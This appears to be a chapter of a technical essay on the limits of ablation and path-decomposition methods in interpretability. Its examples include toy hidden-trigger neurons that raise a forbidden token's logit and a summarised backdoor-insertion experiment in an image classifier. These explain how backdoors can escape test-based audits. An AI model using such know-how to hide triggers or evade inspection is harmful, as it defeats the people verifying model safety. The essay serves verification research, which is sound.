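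Wright's method requires the researcher to supply the causal diagram. As Denis and Legerski stress, it measures the strength of the assumed relations but cannot establish that they are causal. Neural network researchers have an advantage here, because the architecture gives them the diagram and the weights give them the coefficients.

### Four paths that sum to zero

Take the two-layer scalar network again, now with $a = 2$ and $b = -1$. The first layer adds $2x$ to the stream, which then holds $3x$. The second layer reads $3x$ and adds $-3x$. The four paths contribute

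$$x + 2x - x - 2x = 0.$$

In this fixed linear network, the zero total proves that the behaviour is absent. The output is zero for every $x$, so it stays below any positive threshold, and this can be established without running the network.

The same sum is not evidence that the parts are absent, because all four terms are nonzero whenever $x$ is nonzero. Removing the first layer deletes $2x$ and $-2x$, and the output stays at zero. Someone who tested only that layer would conclude that it does nothing, although it triples the number in the stream. Removing only the second layer leaves an output of $3x$.

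The first layer's output has a direct effect of 1 on the network's output, because the stream carries it there unchanged. It also has an indirect effect of $-1$ through the second layer. The total effect is their sum, zero. Direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect in a linear system, but they may not in a nonlinear one.

The output stays at zero under some changes to the network but not others. It equals $(1+a)(1+b)x$, so it is zero for any value of $a$ as long as $b$ is exactly $-1$. If further training moves $b$ to $-0.9$ while $a$ stays at $2$, the output becomes $0.3x$. A proof for the old weights doesn't cover the new ones, and here even a small change to one layer makes the output nonzero because that layer no longer fully cancels the other's contribution.

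### Suppression in social science

Social scientists call this pattern suppression or inconsistent mediation. Suppose $X$ affects $Y$ directly with coefficient $c$ and affects a mediator $M$ with coefficient $\alpha$, and $M$ affects $Y$ with coefficient $\beta$. The total effect of $X$ on $Y$ is $c + \alpha\beta$, which can be close to zero when $c$ and $\alpha\beta$ have opposite signs.

For a long time, the standard procedure was to look for mediators only if $X$ and $Y$ were associated. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood warned in 2000 that this procedure can miss real mediation when the two effects oppose each other, and Zhao, Lynch and Chen argued in 2010 against requiring a significant total effect. More recently, *Number of children and maternal mental health*, a study of Chinese mothers, found no significant association between number of children and mental health among employed mothers.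 But it did find a positive indirect effect on anxiety through family conflict, estimated at 0.045 with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 0.072.

If the diagram is wrong, though, the same figures can appear even when the path doesn't exist. *CRP and SAA1 Haplotypes* tested whether variants of a gene that affects blood levels of the protein SAA also affect another protein, CRP. The variants' total effects on CRP were small and not significant. Their indirect effects through SAA were highly significant, and their direct effects were about as large with the opposite sign, which the paper describes as suppression.

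There is a simpler explanation, since inflammation raises both proteins. Suppose SAA equals the gene's effect $g$ plus inflammation $I$, while CRP equals $I$ alone. Then CRP is SAA minus $g$, so a regression of CRP on both gives SAA a coefficient of 1 and the gene a coefficient of $-1$. The analysis would report an indirect effect of 1 and a direct effect of $-1$, even though the gene has no influence on CRP by any route. The published numbers cannot tell us which explanation is right. (A non-significant total isn't a measured zero either, although, as *Linear Statistical Models for Causation* notes, researchers commonly treat it as one.)

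### The assumption of faithfulness

Cancellation causes more trouble for causal discovery, which tries to infer the diagram itself from data. Many of its algorithms remove the arrow between two variables if they find the variables uncorrelated, either overall or with some set of other variables held fixed. They therefore have to assume faithfulness, which means that every independence relation in the data follows from missing arrows in the diagram, and exact cancellation violates this assumption.

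Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, start with three variables in which $X_1$ affects $X_2$ and both affect $X_3$. The covariance of $X_1$ and $X_3$ is

$$a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23}.$$

With coefficients of 0.5 from $X_1$ to $X_2$, 0.8 from $X_2$ to $X_3$ and $-0.4$ from $X_1$ to $X_3$, the covariance between $X_1$ and $X_3$ is zero although all three direct effects are nonzero.

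Exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients come from a continuous distribution, which is the usual reason given for ruling it out. But an algorithm with finite data can't distinguish zero from a very small number. It needs strong faithfulness, which requires every correlation that the diagram doesn't force to be zero to have an absolute value above some $\lambda$. For $n$ observations, $\lambda$ must be roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $\lambda = 0.01$ corresponds to about 10,000 observations.

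If the three coefficients are drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, the chance that the correlation of $X_1$ and $X_3$ falls within 0.01 of zero is a little over 1%. That is the chance for one relation, but ten variables have 11,520 relations, because they form 45 pairs and each pair has 256 possible sets of other variables to hold fixed. Some of these relations are zero by design, but a single accidental near-zero among the rest violates strong faithfulness. Uhler and colleagues found that the share of coefficient settings that violate it can be "surprisingly large" even with ten variables, about two neighbours each and $\lambda = 0.01$.

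They also point out that the problem disappears if the order of the variables is known, because the researcher can then estimate each arrow separately. The order of a neural network's layers is known, so someone who reads the weights doesn't need to assume faithfulness, but someone who judges a component only by what happens when it is removed does. The argument from random coefficients is also weaker for a trained network, because training rewards the right total regardless of how much the paths cancel.

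### Backup and negative heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported cancellation in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. The paper traced how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". It measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name, which averaged 3.56.

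Three heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two negative name movers also attend to the name but lower its logit. The researchers ablated all three name movers, replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences containing unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to contribute to the correct name, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest of them backup name movers.

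They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled that out as a general explanation, because they found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They compared each layer's direct and total effects on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured the direct effect by multiplying the layer's output by the unembedding matrix, with everything else fixed. They measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output from another prompt and letting later layers respond.

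For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation should also damage later layers that depend on the ablated one. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer, and late MLP layers that had been lowering that answer's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

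In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but its size varied greatly from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

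Part of it has nothing to do with any other head or neuron. Before unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If the head feeds only the final stream, the change in a logit $\ell$ is

$$\Delta \ell = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE},$$

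where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.3 of it, and ablation shrinks the stream by enough to make $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is $+0.3$ and the second is about $-0.31$, so the logit hardly moves. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat the figure as a rough indication.

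### Standing opposition or a dormant reserve

Repair can occur without anything switching on when a part is missing. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by adding $-0.7x$. Removing the first also removes the response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Both paths were active before the removal, and the sum of their effects is the first component's ordinary total effect.

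Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Rather than delete these neurons, the researchers varied their signal by degrees. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model and $-1$ when the neuron has the value it would take on the opposite statement, with 0 halfway between. If a later unit switches on only when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If it has been opposing the signal all along, the contribution should follow a straight line,

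$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

with a negative slope $\gamma$.

The straight line fitted well, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses. Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers had chosen these units because their output weights favour or disfavour words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 negative slopes to 16 positive ones shouldn't be generalised. On the sentences with two names in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal. The line holds only between $-1$ and 1, beyond which the response levels off.

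*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the backup heads of GPT-2 small as dormant. In its version of the test, removing the three name movers lowered the margin by 0.28 from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. The paper also proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit by its activity, its output derivative and the effect of ablating it alone.

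A linear example shows how the two descriptions can fit together. Let unit $p$ output $x$, let unit $q$ output $x - p$, and let the network's output be $p + q$. In the intact network, $q$ outputs zero on every input, like a unit with no inputs. If we remove $p$, then $q$ outputs $x$ and the network's output is unchanged. So $q$ is dormant because two paths into it cancel. In the notation of Ahmad and colleagues, its own contribution is $x$ and its slope is $-x$, which sum to zero at full dose. An expansion into separate paths shows both terms, while a measurement of $q$'s output shows only their sum. This depends on the coefficients being fixed. If a backup head works by attending to a name that it doesn't attend to in the intact model, the attention weights recorded from that model don't reveal the backup behaviour.

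To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablated each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model alone. But the method requires knowing in advance which heads to remove. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depth, whose removal did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, worse than chance. GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads, so trying them all would take a lot of compute even in a very small model.

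### How much is cancelling

Components of a language model normally oppose one another, according to one recent count. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split the logit of the predicted token into contributions from individual MLP neurons and attention channels in 18 models. At the median, the contributions against the token were seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour, so about eight units of support and seven of opposition leave a net of one. If the opposition shrank by a tenth and the support stayed the same, the net contribution would rise by 70%.

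Oskin thinks most of the opposing mass maintains the residual stream rather than supporting a rival prediction. That may well be right, but either way the total is a small remainder left after larger effects cancel. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that the outputs of adjacent layers also point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about $-0.2$. The outputs of layers further apart are mostly unrelated or aligned.

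Neighbouring layers also gave the clearest departures from additivity in *Accordion* (2026), a study of a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat, but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. For four sets of adjacent layers, the joint increase was 15% to 33% of the sum of the separate increases, compared with 96% to 103% for layers spaced four apart. The paper says this doesn't identify a compensation mechanism, but cancellation would produce the same pattern. In the scalar network with $a = 2$ and $b = -1$, removing the second layer alone changes the output by $3x$ and removing the first alone changes nothing, but removing both changes it by only $x$.

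Backups depart from additivity in the opposite direction, since removing $p$ or $q$ alone has no effect but removing both eliminates the behaviour. The sum of the single-removal effects can therefore overstate or understate the joint effect.

The most detailed accounts come from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, who worked with the same kind of two-name sentence. They ablated heads that retrieve the correct name and split the result exactly:

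$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution they removed and $H$ is the loss of margin at the output. $R$ is the release of suppression, which is how much less the suppressing heads lower the correct name after the ablation. $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. They then repeated the ablation while holding the main backup heads, or both the backup and the suppressing heads, at their outputs from the intact model. The table gives the loss of margin, in logits, for the two smallest and two largest models they tested, all from the Pythia family. A negative loss means the ablation improved the margin.

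| Parameters | Contribution removed | Loss, all parts free to respond | Loss, backups held fixed | Loss, backups and suppressors held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In the smallest model, the heads would appear useless or slightly harmful under a plain ablation. But when the other heads are held fixed, removing them causes a loss of 0.728 logits, almost all of what they contributed. In the largest model, about two thirds of the loss reaches the output even when the rest of the model can respond. Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the difference to suppression, which removes about 25% of the margin in the intact 410-million-parameter model and 5% in the 12-billion-parameter one, so the larger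 model has less suppression to release.

These results, from six models and one task, are weak evidence that compensation fades in still larger models. Individual backup heads also remained active at 12 billion parameters. Freezing them raised the loss by about 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. The researchers suspect that many small responses cancel one another, but they have not tested this.

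The same study shows that compensation can also hide unintended damage. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in the 410-million-parameter model at very low precision, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

### When removing a component changes nothing

Inferring that a component does nothing because ablating it changed nothing assumes faithfulness. The experiment measures one total effect, for one replacement value, on some set of inputs, while the rest of the network responds to the ablation. The inference, however, covers every path that leaves the component. That conclusion follows only if no paths cancel and no other part of the network compensates, and the measurements above are good reason not to assume this.

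This is a limited problem when searching for the main parts of a mechanism. Rushing and Nanda observe that a few components matter far more than the rest and that repair is usually partial, so an important head still tends to stand out. A claim that a behaviour is absent lacks this protection because it relies on the results that come out near zero.

A null result supports the narrower claim that, on text like the test set and with the rest of the model unchanged, replacing this component makes little difference on average. That may be all an engineer needs to know before deleting it. The result doesn't support a structural claim, and it is weak evidence that the model lacks whatever the component would do on its own. If a head raises the logit of a forbidden token and a later head responds by lowering it by the same amount, ablating the first head leaves the logit where it was. Someone who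 concluded from this that nothing in the model promotes the token would not expect the logit to rise if further training weakened the second head.

Testing every component in turn doesn't fix the problem. In the network with output $p + q$, each unit appears irrelevant when tested alone, even though together the units produce the entire output. Holding later components at their intact values, as Gupta and colleagues did, exposes this kind of masking because it stops those components from responding. But if all later components are held fixed, the test measures only a component's direct effect, so a component that acts entirely through later ones still appears to do nothing.

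Joint ablations can catch what both tests miss, if someone picks the right set. Wang and colleagues formally require this of a proposed circuit, and call it complete if, for every subset of its parts, removing that subset has nearly the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model. There are too many subsets to check them all. Their 26-head circuit looked complete when they removed random subsets or subsets made up of one type of head, since the discrepancies were small. They then built subsets one part at a time, choosing each addition to make the discrepancy as large as possible, and found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original margin.

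## Path contributions that change with the input

In the scalar network with $a = 2$ and $b = -1$, the paths cancel and sum to zero for every input because the coefficients are constants. In a transformer, the attention weights and neuron activity vary with the text, so paths that cancel on one text may not cancel on another.

### The factors that vary

Consider a path in a one-layer model that runs from the token at position $j$, through one attention head, to the logit of token $k$ at position $i$. On a text $X$ it contributes

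$$c(X) = \frac{A_{ij}(X)}{S_i(X)}\,M_{k,t_j}, \qquad A_{ij}(X) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Only the OV table $M$ is the same for all texts. The attention weight depends on the QK scores $s_{im}$ of every position up to $i$, and the normalisation factor $S_i(X)$ depends on every component that adds to the stream at position $i$.

A path through an MLP neuron has a further factor, which depends on the neuron's input. ReLU leaves a positive input unchanged and returns zero otherwise, so a ReLU neuron multiplies its input by 1 or 0. GELU, a common alternative in language models, multiplies the input by a factor that varies smoothly between 0 and 1.

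The final normalisation is the least problematic because it divides every contribution by the same positive number, so contributions that sum to exactly zero still sum to zero afterwards. Normalisation before an MLP layer can have a larger effect, because rescaling a neuron's input relative to its bias can switch the neuron on or off.

If we fix all these factors at the values they take on one text, the whole network becomes linear. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for models of several families and sizes. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the linear version reproduced each model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. *TensorLens* (2026) goes further by combining the factors and matrices into one linear operator for the entire transformer. But both methods produce a different operator for each text, so an almost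 perfect match on one text is no evidence about what the model does on another.

### What frozen attention leaves out

In an attention-only model, freezing the attention is enough to make the logits linear in the tokens. To see this in the one-layer formula, write each token as a vector $t_j$ with a 1 in that token's own entry and 0 everywhere else, and replace the softmax with the weights $\bar A^h_{ij}$ recorded on one text:

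$$\ell_i = D\,t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \bar A^h_{ij}\, M^h t_j.$$

Everything that multiplies a token vector is now a constant. If we replace an earlier token $t_j$ with $t'$, the frozen formula predicts that the logits change by $\sum_h \bar A^h_{ij} M^h (t' - t_j)$, whatever the other tokens are.

The real model would recompute the attention, which can change the result a lot. Suppose a head gives 100 ordinary tokens a score of 0 each, so each gets a weight of 0.01. In the head's OV table, all of these tokens have an entry of 0 for some forbidden token. A rare trigger token has a score of 6 and an entry of 10. If the trigger replaces one of the 100 tokens, the frozen formula predicts that the forbidden token's logit rises by 0.1. In the real model, the trigger's weight is $e^6/(e^6+99)$, or about 0.80, so the logit rises by about 8.

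A researcher who read the full QK and OV tables would find both unusual entries. The frozen expansion contains only the attention weights from the recorded text, which don't show the scores of tokens absent from that text.

This limitation also affects methods for much larger models. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces paths through an image generator and treats the attention probabilities as constants. Its graphs therefore show where attention moves information but not why the model attends there. According to the paper, earlier circuit tracing in language models has the same limitation.

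### How induction heads escape the logit expansion

In a two-layer model, the second layer's attention scores also depend on what the first layer has written to the stream. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and let $r_j = \sum_m A_{jm} W_{OV}\, e_m$ be what one first-layer head adds to the stream there. A second-layer head with matrix $W_{QK}$ then computes the score

$$s_{ij} = (e_i + r_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(e_j + r_j),$$

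which multiplies out to

$$e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + r_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j + r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j.$$

The term with $r_i$ alone comes from a change to the query at the destination position, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition. The term with $r_j$ alone comes from a change to the key at the source position, which they call K-composition. With twelve first-layer heads, each side of the product has 13 parts, so each attention score has 169 terms.

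An induction head needs only the K-composition term. If the first-layer head attends to the preceding token, then $r_j$ is approximately $W_{OV}\, e_{j-1}$, and the term becomes

$$e_i^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}\, e_{j-1}.$$

This compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. If the matrix product scores equal tokens highly, the head at the second "Mr" in "Mr Dursley … Mr" attends to "Dursley" and raises that token's logit.

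In the logit expansion, this effect appears in a single-head term, $A^{h_2}_{ij} M^{h_2}_{k,t_j}$. That term contains no matrix from the first-layer head $h_1$, which affects it only through the attention weight $A^{h_2}_{ij}$. Suppose the K-composition term adds 8 to the score of one position out of 100, and the other scores are 0. The attention weight at that position is about 0.97, but only 0.01 if we remove $h_1$. If the OV table has an entry of 5 for the repeated token, its logit rises by 4.8 with $h_1$ and by 0.05 without it. The virtual-head term $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$ can be exactly zero in both cases.

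Small OV terms therefore do not rule out such an interaction, and Elhage and colleagues' virtual-head ablation could not detect one because it froze the attention patterns. The researchers first ran the model and saved the heads' outputs without adding them to the stream, which left only the direct path. They then ran the model again, adding the outputs saved from the previous run, which restored the paths through one head. Each further run restored paths that were one head longer. But the induction head still attended to "Dursley" in every run, because the researchers had recorded its attention pattern while the first-layer head was working.

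Gradients can also miss the connection. The derivative of an attention weight $A$ with respect to its own score is $A(1-A)$, which is only about 0.03 when $A$ is 0.97. Elhage and colleagues note that when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a gradient-based method will therefore assign little importance to the earlier "Mr", although the head would not have attended to "Dursley" without it.

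They also report that an induction head with nothing to match attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. The head would therefore seem inert on a test set without repeated words, because its ability appears only when the text repeats.

Several groups now study attention scores directly. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and add these interactions to their graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space in which a head compares tokens into interpretable parts. This work can recover influences that frozen attention hides. To support a claim about all inputs, however, it would have to account for every pattern the head could produce, including on texts outside the study.

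### A perfect zero on half the inputs

MLP layers can hide a behaviour even more completely. Take a network in which the input $x$ reaches the output directly and also passes through one neuron, which subtracts $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$:

$$f(x) = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

At $x = 2$ the paths contribute 2 and $-2$. They cancel exactly for every $x \ge 0$, so a researcher who tested only non-negative inputs would measure an output of 0 every time, however many they tried. At $x = -3$ the neuron is off and the paths contribute $-3$ and 0, so the output is $-3$.

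If the unwanted behaviour is a negative output, the tests have missed it. Finer measurements on positive inputs would not help, because the slope of $f$ is also zero for every positive $x$. Removing the neuron would not help either. On positive inputs, this changes the output to $x$, which shows that two strong effects were cancelling, but not that one of them can disappear.

This network is so small that anyone who reads its formula can see the problem. The same thing is harder to spot in a neuron that responds to a combination of tokens. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ each be 1 if a particular token is present in the text and 0 if it is absent, and let the neuron compute

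$$n = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 + u_3 - 2).$$

$n$ is 1 when all three tokens are present and 0 when only one or two are, so every test of single tokens and pairs gives zero. If the neuron adds $20n$ to the logit of a forbidden token, the model has a trigger that requires all three tokens.

Suppose each token occurs independently in one text out of 10,000. All three then occur together in one text out of a trillion, so a billion random texts would have only about a 0.1% chance of including the combination. An attacker who knows the combination needs only one attempt. Here, the combination can be read from the neuron's weights, but in a real model $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ would be outputs of earlier layers, and each could depend on the text in a complicated way.

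### The impossibility theorem for attribution

These examples don't rule out that a cleverer reading of the contributions on one input could predict behaviour on another. Research on feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, includes a theorem on a closely related question. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that methods which are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. Two of the most popular methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a line from a reference input, and SHAP averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features.

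A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ sum to the output minus the average output over a reference distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

Some models add up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. For these models, linearity implies that the score of feature $j$ is the score of $f_j$ alone, which by completeness is $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$.

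Suppose we want to use the scores at $x$ to tell whether the output rises or stays flat when one feature increases slightly. The theorem assumes that the class of models is moderately rich, so that a model can change away from $x$ while staying the same near it. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The reference distribution must also put some weight outside the region near $x$. Under these assumptions, for any rule that turns scores into an answer, the worst-case rate of correct answers on models whose output rises and the worst-case rate on models whose output stays flat add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

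A case with a single feature shows the idea of the proof. Let $x$ be 0 and let the only reference input be 5, so the score is $f(0) - f(5)$. One model outputs 0 everywhere. Another outputs $z$ for inputs $z$ between $-1$ and 1, then falls linearly to 0 at $z = 5$. Both models have a score of 0, although one is flat near $x$ and the other rises. If a rule outputs "rises" with probability $q$ when the score is 0, it is correct for the rising model with probability $q$ and for the flat one with probability $1-q$. To extend the argument to many features, we can add the same functions of the other features to both models, which leaves their scores equal.

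The example also shows that a model can be sensitive to a feature whose score is zero. Linear models are an exception to the theorem because their slope is the same near $x$ and far away, so the score reveals it. For models whose output can change only at a limited rate, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of running the model on enough changed inputs and looking at the results. This works well for a small region and a few features, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of features that may change together.

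The theorem doesn't carry over directly to path expansions. It is about rules that use only the feature scores, whereas a researcher with a path expansion also has the weights. The contributions in a path expansion also sum to the output itself, with no reference value subtracted. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that feature scores cannot sum to the output if they must also be zero whenever the model is constant, because a constant model with output 5 would need scores that are all zero and yet sum to 5. A path expansion avoids this contradiction by having a path for the constant.

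Path contributions still have the same weakness. Suppose we replace the neuron in $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with a linear unit that subtracts $x$, so that the new network outputs zero for every input. At every non-negative $x$, its two paths contribute the same amounts as in the original network. No rule that relies only on those contributions can therefore distinguish the new network from the original, which outputs $-3$ at $x = -3$. These are worst-case results, and contributions may still be informative about the networks people actually train, but a claim about every input needs some further fact that rules out the bad case.

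### Restricting the domain or fixing the coefficients

One such fact is a limit on the inputs. If $x$ is the output of an earlier ReLU neuron, the architecture ensures that it is never negative, so $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is zero for every input the network can receive. If the limit only describes typical inputs, the proof covers only those inputs, and an attacker can use others. Another approach, used in worst-case proofs, is to bound each varying coefficient over the whole domain.

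A more radical approach is to change the architecture so that the coefficients don't vary. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study MLP layers that compute two linear functions of their input, $Wx$ and $Vx$, and multiply them entry by entry. Many current language models use a similar layer with an activation function on one of the two factors. Without that function, the layer's effect on any chosen output is a quadratic polynomial with a fixed symmetric matrix $Q$,

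$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2,$$

where the $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of $Q$ (perpendicular directions of length 1) and the $\lambda_i$ are their eigenvalues. Both come from the weights alone.

This supports claims about a layer that hold for every input. If no eigenvalue is positive, the layer cannot raise that output on any input. Otherwise, the layer can raise the output by at most the largest eigenvalue times $\lVert x \rVert^2$. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ has eigenvalues $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so it cannot exceed 2 for inputs with norm 2 or less. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ mark the presence of two rare tokens, their product is zero on almost every text, but its coefficient still appears in $Q$.

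Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle whose task is to find the hidden rule behind an image classifier. The rule was to label a handwritten digit "true" if it resembled a particular "1" or its negative. Earlier solvers had used the training images and a hint. In a bilinear version of the classifier, $Q$ had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector alone was enough to do the task. Because the formula squares $v_i^\top x$, the eigenvector responds to both the target and its negative.

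The researchers could discard all but a handful of the eigenvectors in their digit classifiers and lose about 0.01% accuracy, averaged over test images. The weights also give a worst-case bound, since discarding eigenvalues no larger than $\varepsilon$ in size changes the output by at most $\varepsilon\lVert x \rVert^2$ for any input $x$. The pruning experiments on ordinary networks had no comparable guarantee.

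Making a whole transformer polynomial also requires replacing softmax. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use bilinear attention, which multiplies two sets of attention scores. Each score is quadratic in the token vectors, so their product has degree four, and multiplying by the value vectors makes the layer a polynomial of degree five. The attention weights are then also polynomials with fixed coefficients, so nothing needs to be frozen. This holds for any number of layers because, as *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) points out, composing polynomials gives another polynomial.

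Such a network cannot behave exactly like $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, because a polynomial that is zero on a whole interval is zero everywhere. But its output can be nearly zero on an interval and large outside it. The polynomial $(x/2)^{20}$ stays below one millionth for $x$ between $-1$ and 1, but at $x = 4$ it is about one million. Someone who can write out the fixed coefficients can see this growth, but tests between $-1$ and 1 would still suggest that the output is negligible.

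Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the fixed coefficients to compare whole models. Their measure, tensor similarity, equals 1 only if one model's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input. They trained a bilinear network to read digits in photographs of house numbers, then added a backdoor by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling those images "9". The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

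A measure that detects the backdoor's insertion should give a higher average similarity between training checkpoints on the same side of the insertion than between checkpoints on opposite sides. The difference between these averages was only 0.09 when comparing outputs on clean images. It was 0.62 on stamped images, but using them requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity gave a difference of 0.24 from the weights alone, and 0.43 when restricted to the output for "9".

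This is encouraging evidence that examining weights can reveal what testing on clean data misses. But the comparison required checkpoints from before the backdoor, so it would not have flagged a model that had the backdoor from the start. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting a change than at finding the components responsible. As a next step, they propose comparing individual paths through a deep polynomial transformer.

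Whether developers would adopt such models depends on how well they perform compared with standard ones. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear MLPs matched a standard gated layer when trained for the same time and did slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports larger performance gaps in some settings and proposes a modified activation to close them. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) showed that an existing model can also be converted, by fine-tuning the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama into a bilinear variant.

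In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) tested bilinear attention in language models with about 500 million parameters. The version with both bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4% more training batches to reach the same loss. Allowing for differences in speed and size, he estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. However, his smaller models did much worse. All his models also normalise the vectors that attention compares, so they are not polynomial throughout.

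Depth is the larger obstacle to a universal claim. A block with bilinear attention and a bilinear MLP has degree ten, so twelve stacked blocks have degree $10^{12}$, with too many coefficients to write out. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead work through the layers one at a time, which gives them the exact average of the product of two models' outputs over Gaussian random inputs. But a universal claim requires the maximum over actual token sequences, and maximizing a polynomial is computationally intractable in general, even at degree four.

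## Whether a path's effect is uniquely defined

Claiming that a path has no effect only makes sense if the path's effect is uniquely defined. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value is consistent with the available data. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the term to ask a different question, whether a network has only one correct decomposition. Access to the weights removes most of the statistical problem but doesn't settle whether the decomposition is unique.

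### The diagram as an assumption

In 1922 Henry Niles of Johns Hopkins University accepted the algebra of Wright's path analysis but rejected its assumption that a researcher can draw up, in advance, a simple diagram that truly represents how the variables act on one another. Denis and Legerski quote him calling this assumption the "basic fallacy". Every cause in the diagram has its own causes, and Niles saw no logical place to stop tracing them back.

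Wright replied in 1923 that he had never claimed to deduce causes from correlations, and that in practice one can isolate part of the universe well enough. In *Wright's path analysis*, Dong (2024) argues that Niles had raised a genuine difficulty, because Wright could not explain what justifies the isolation. The modern answer, which came decades later, is that the outside influences on the diagram must be statistically independent of one another.

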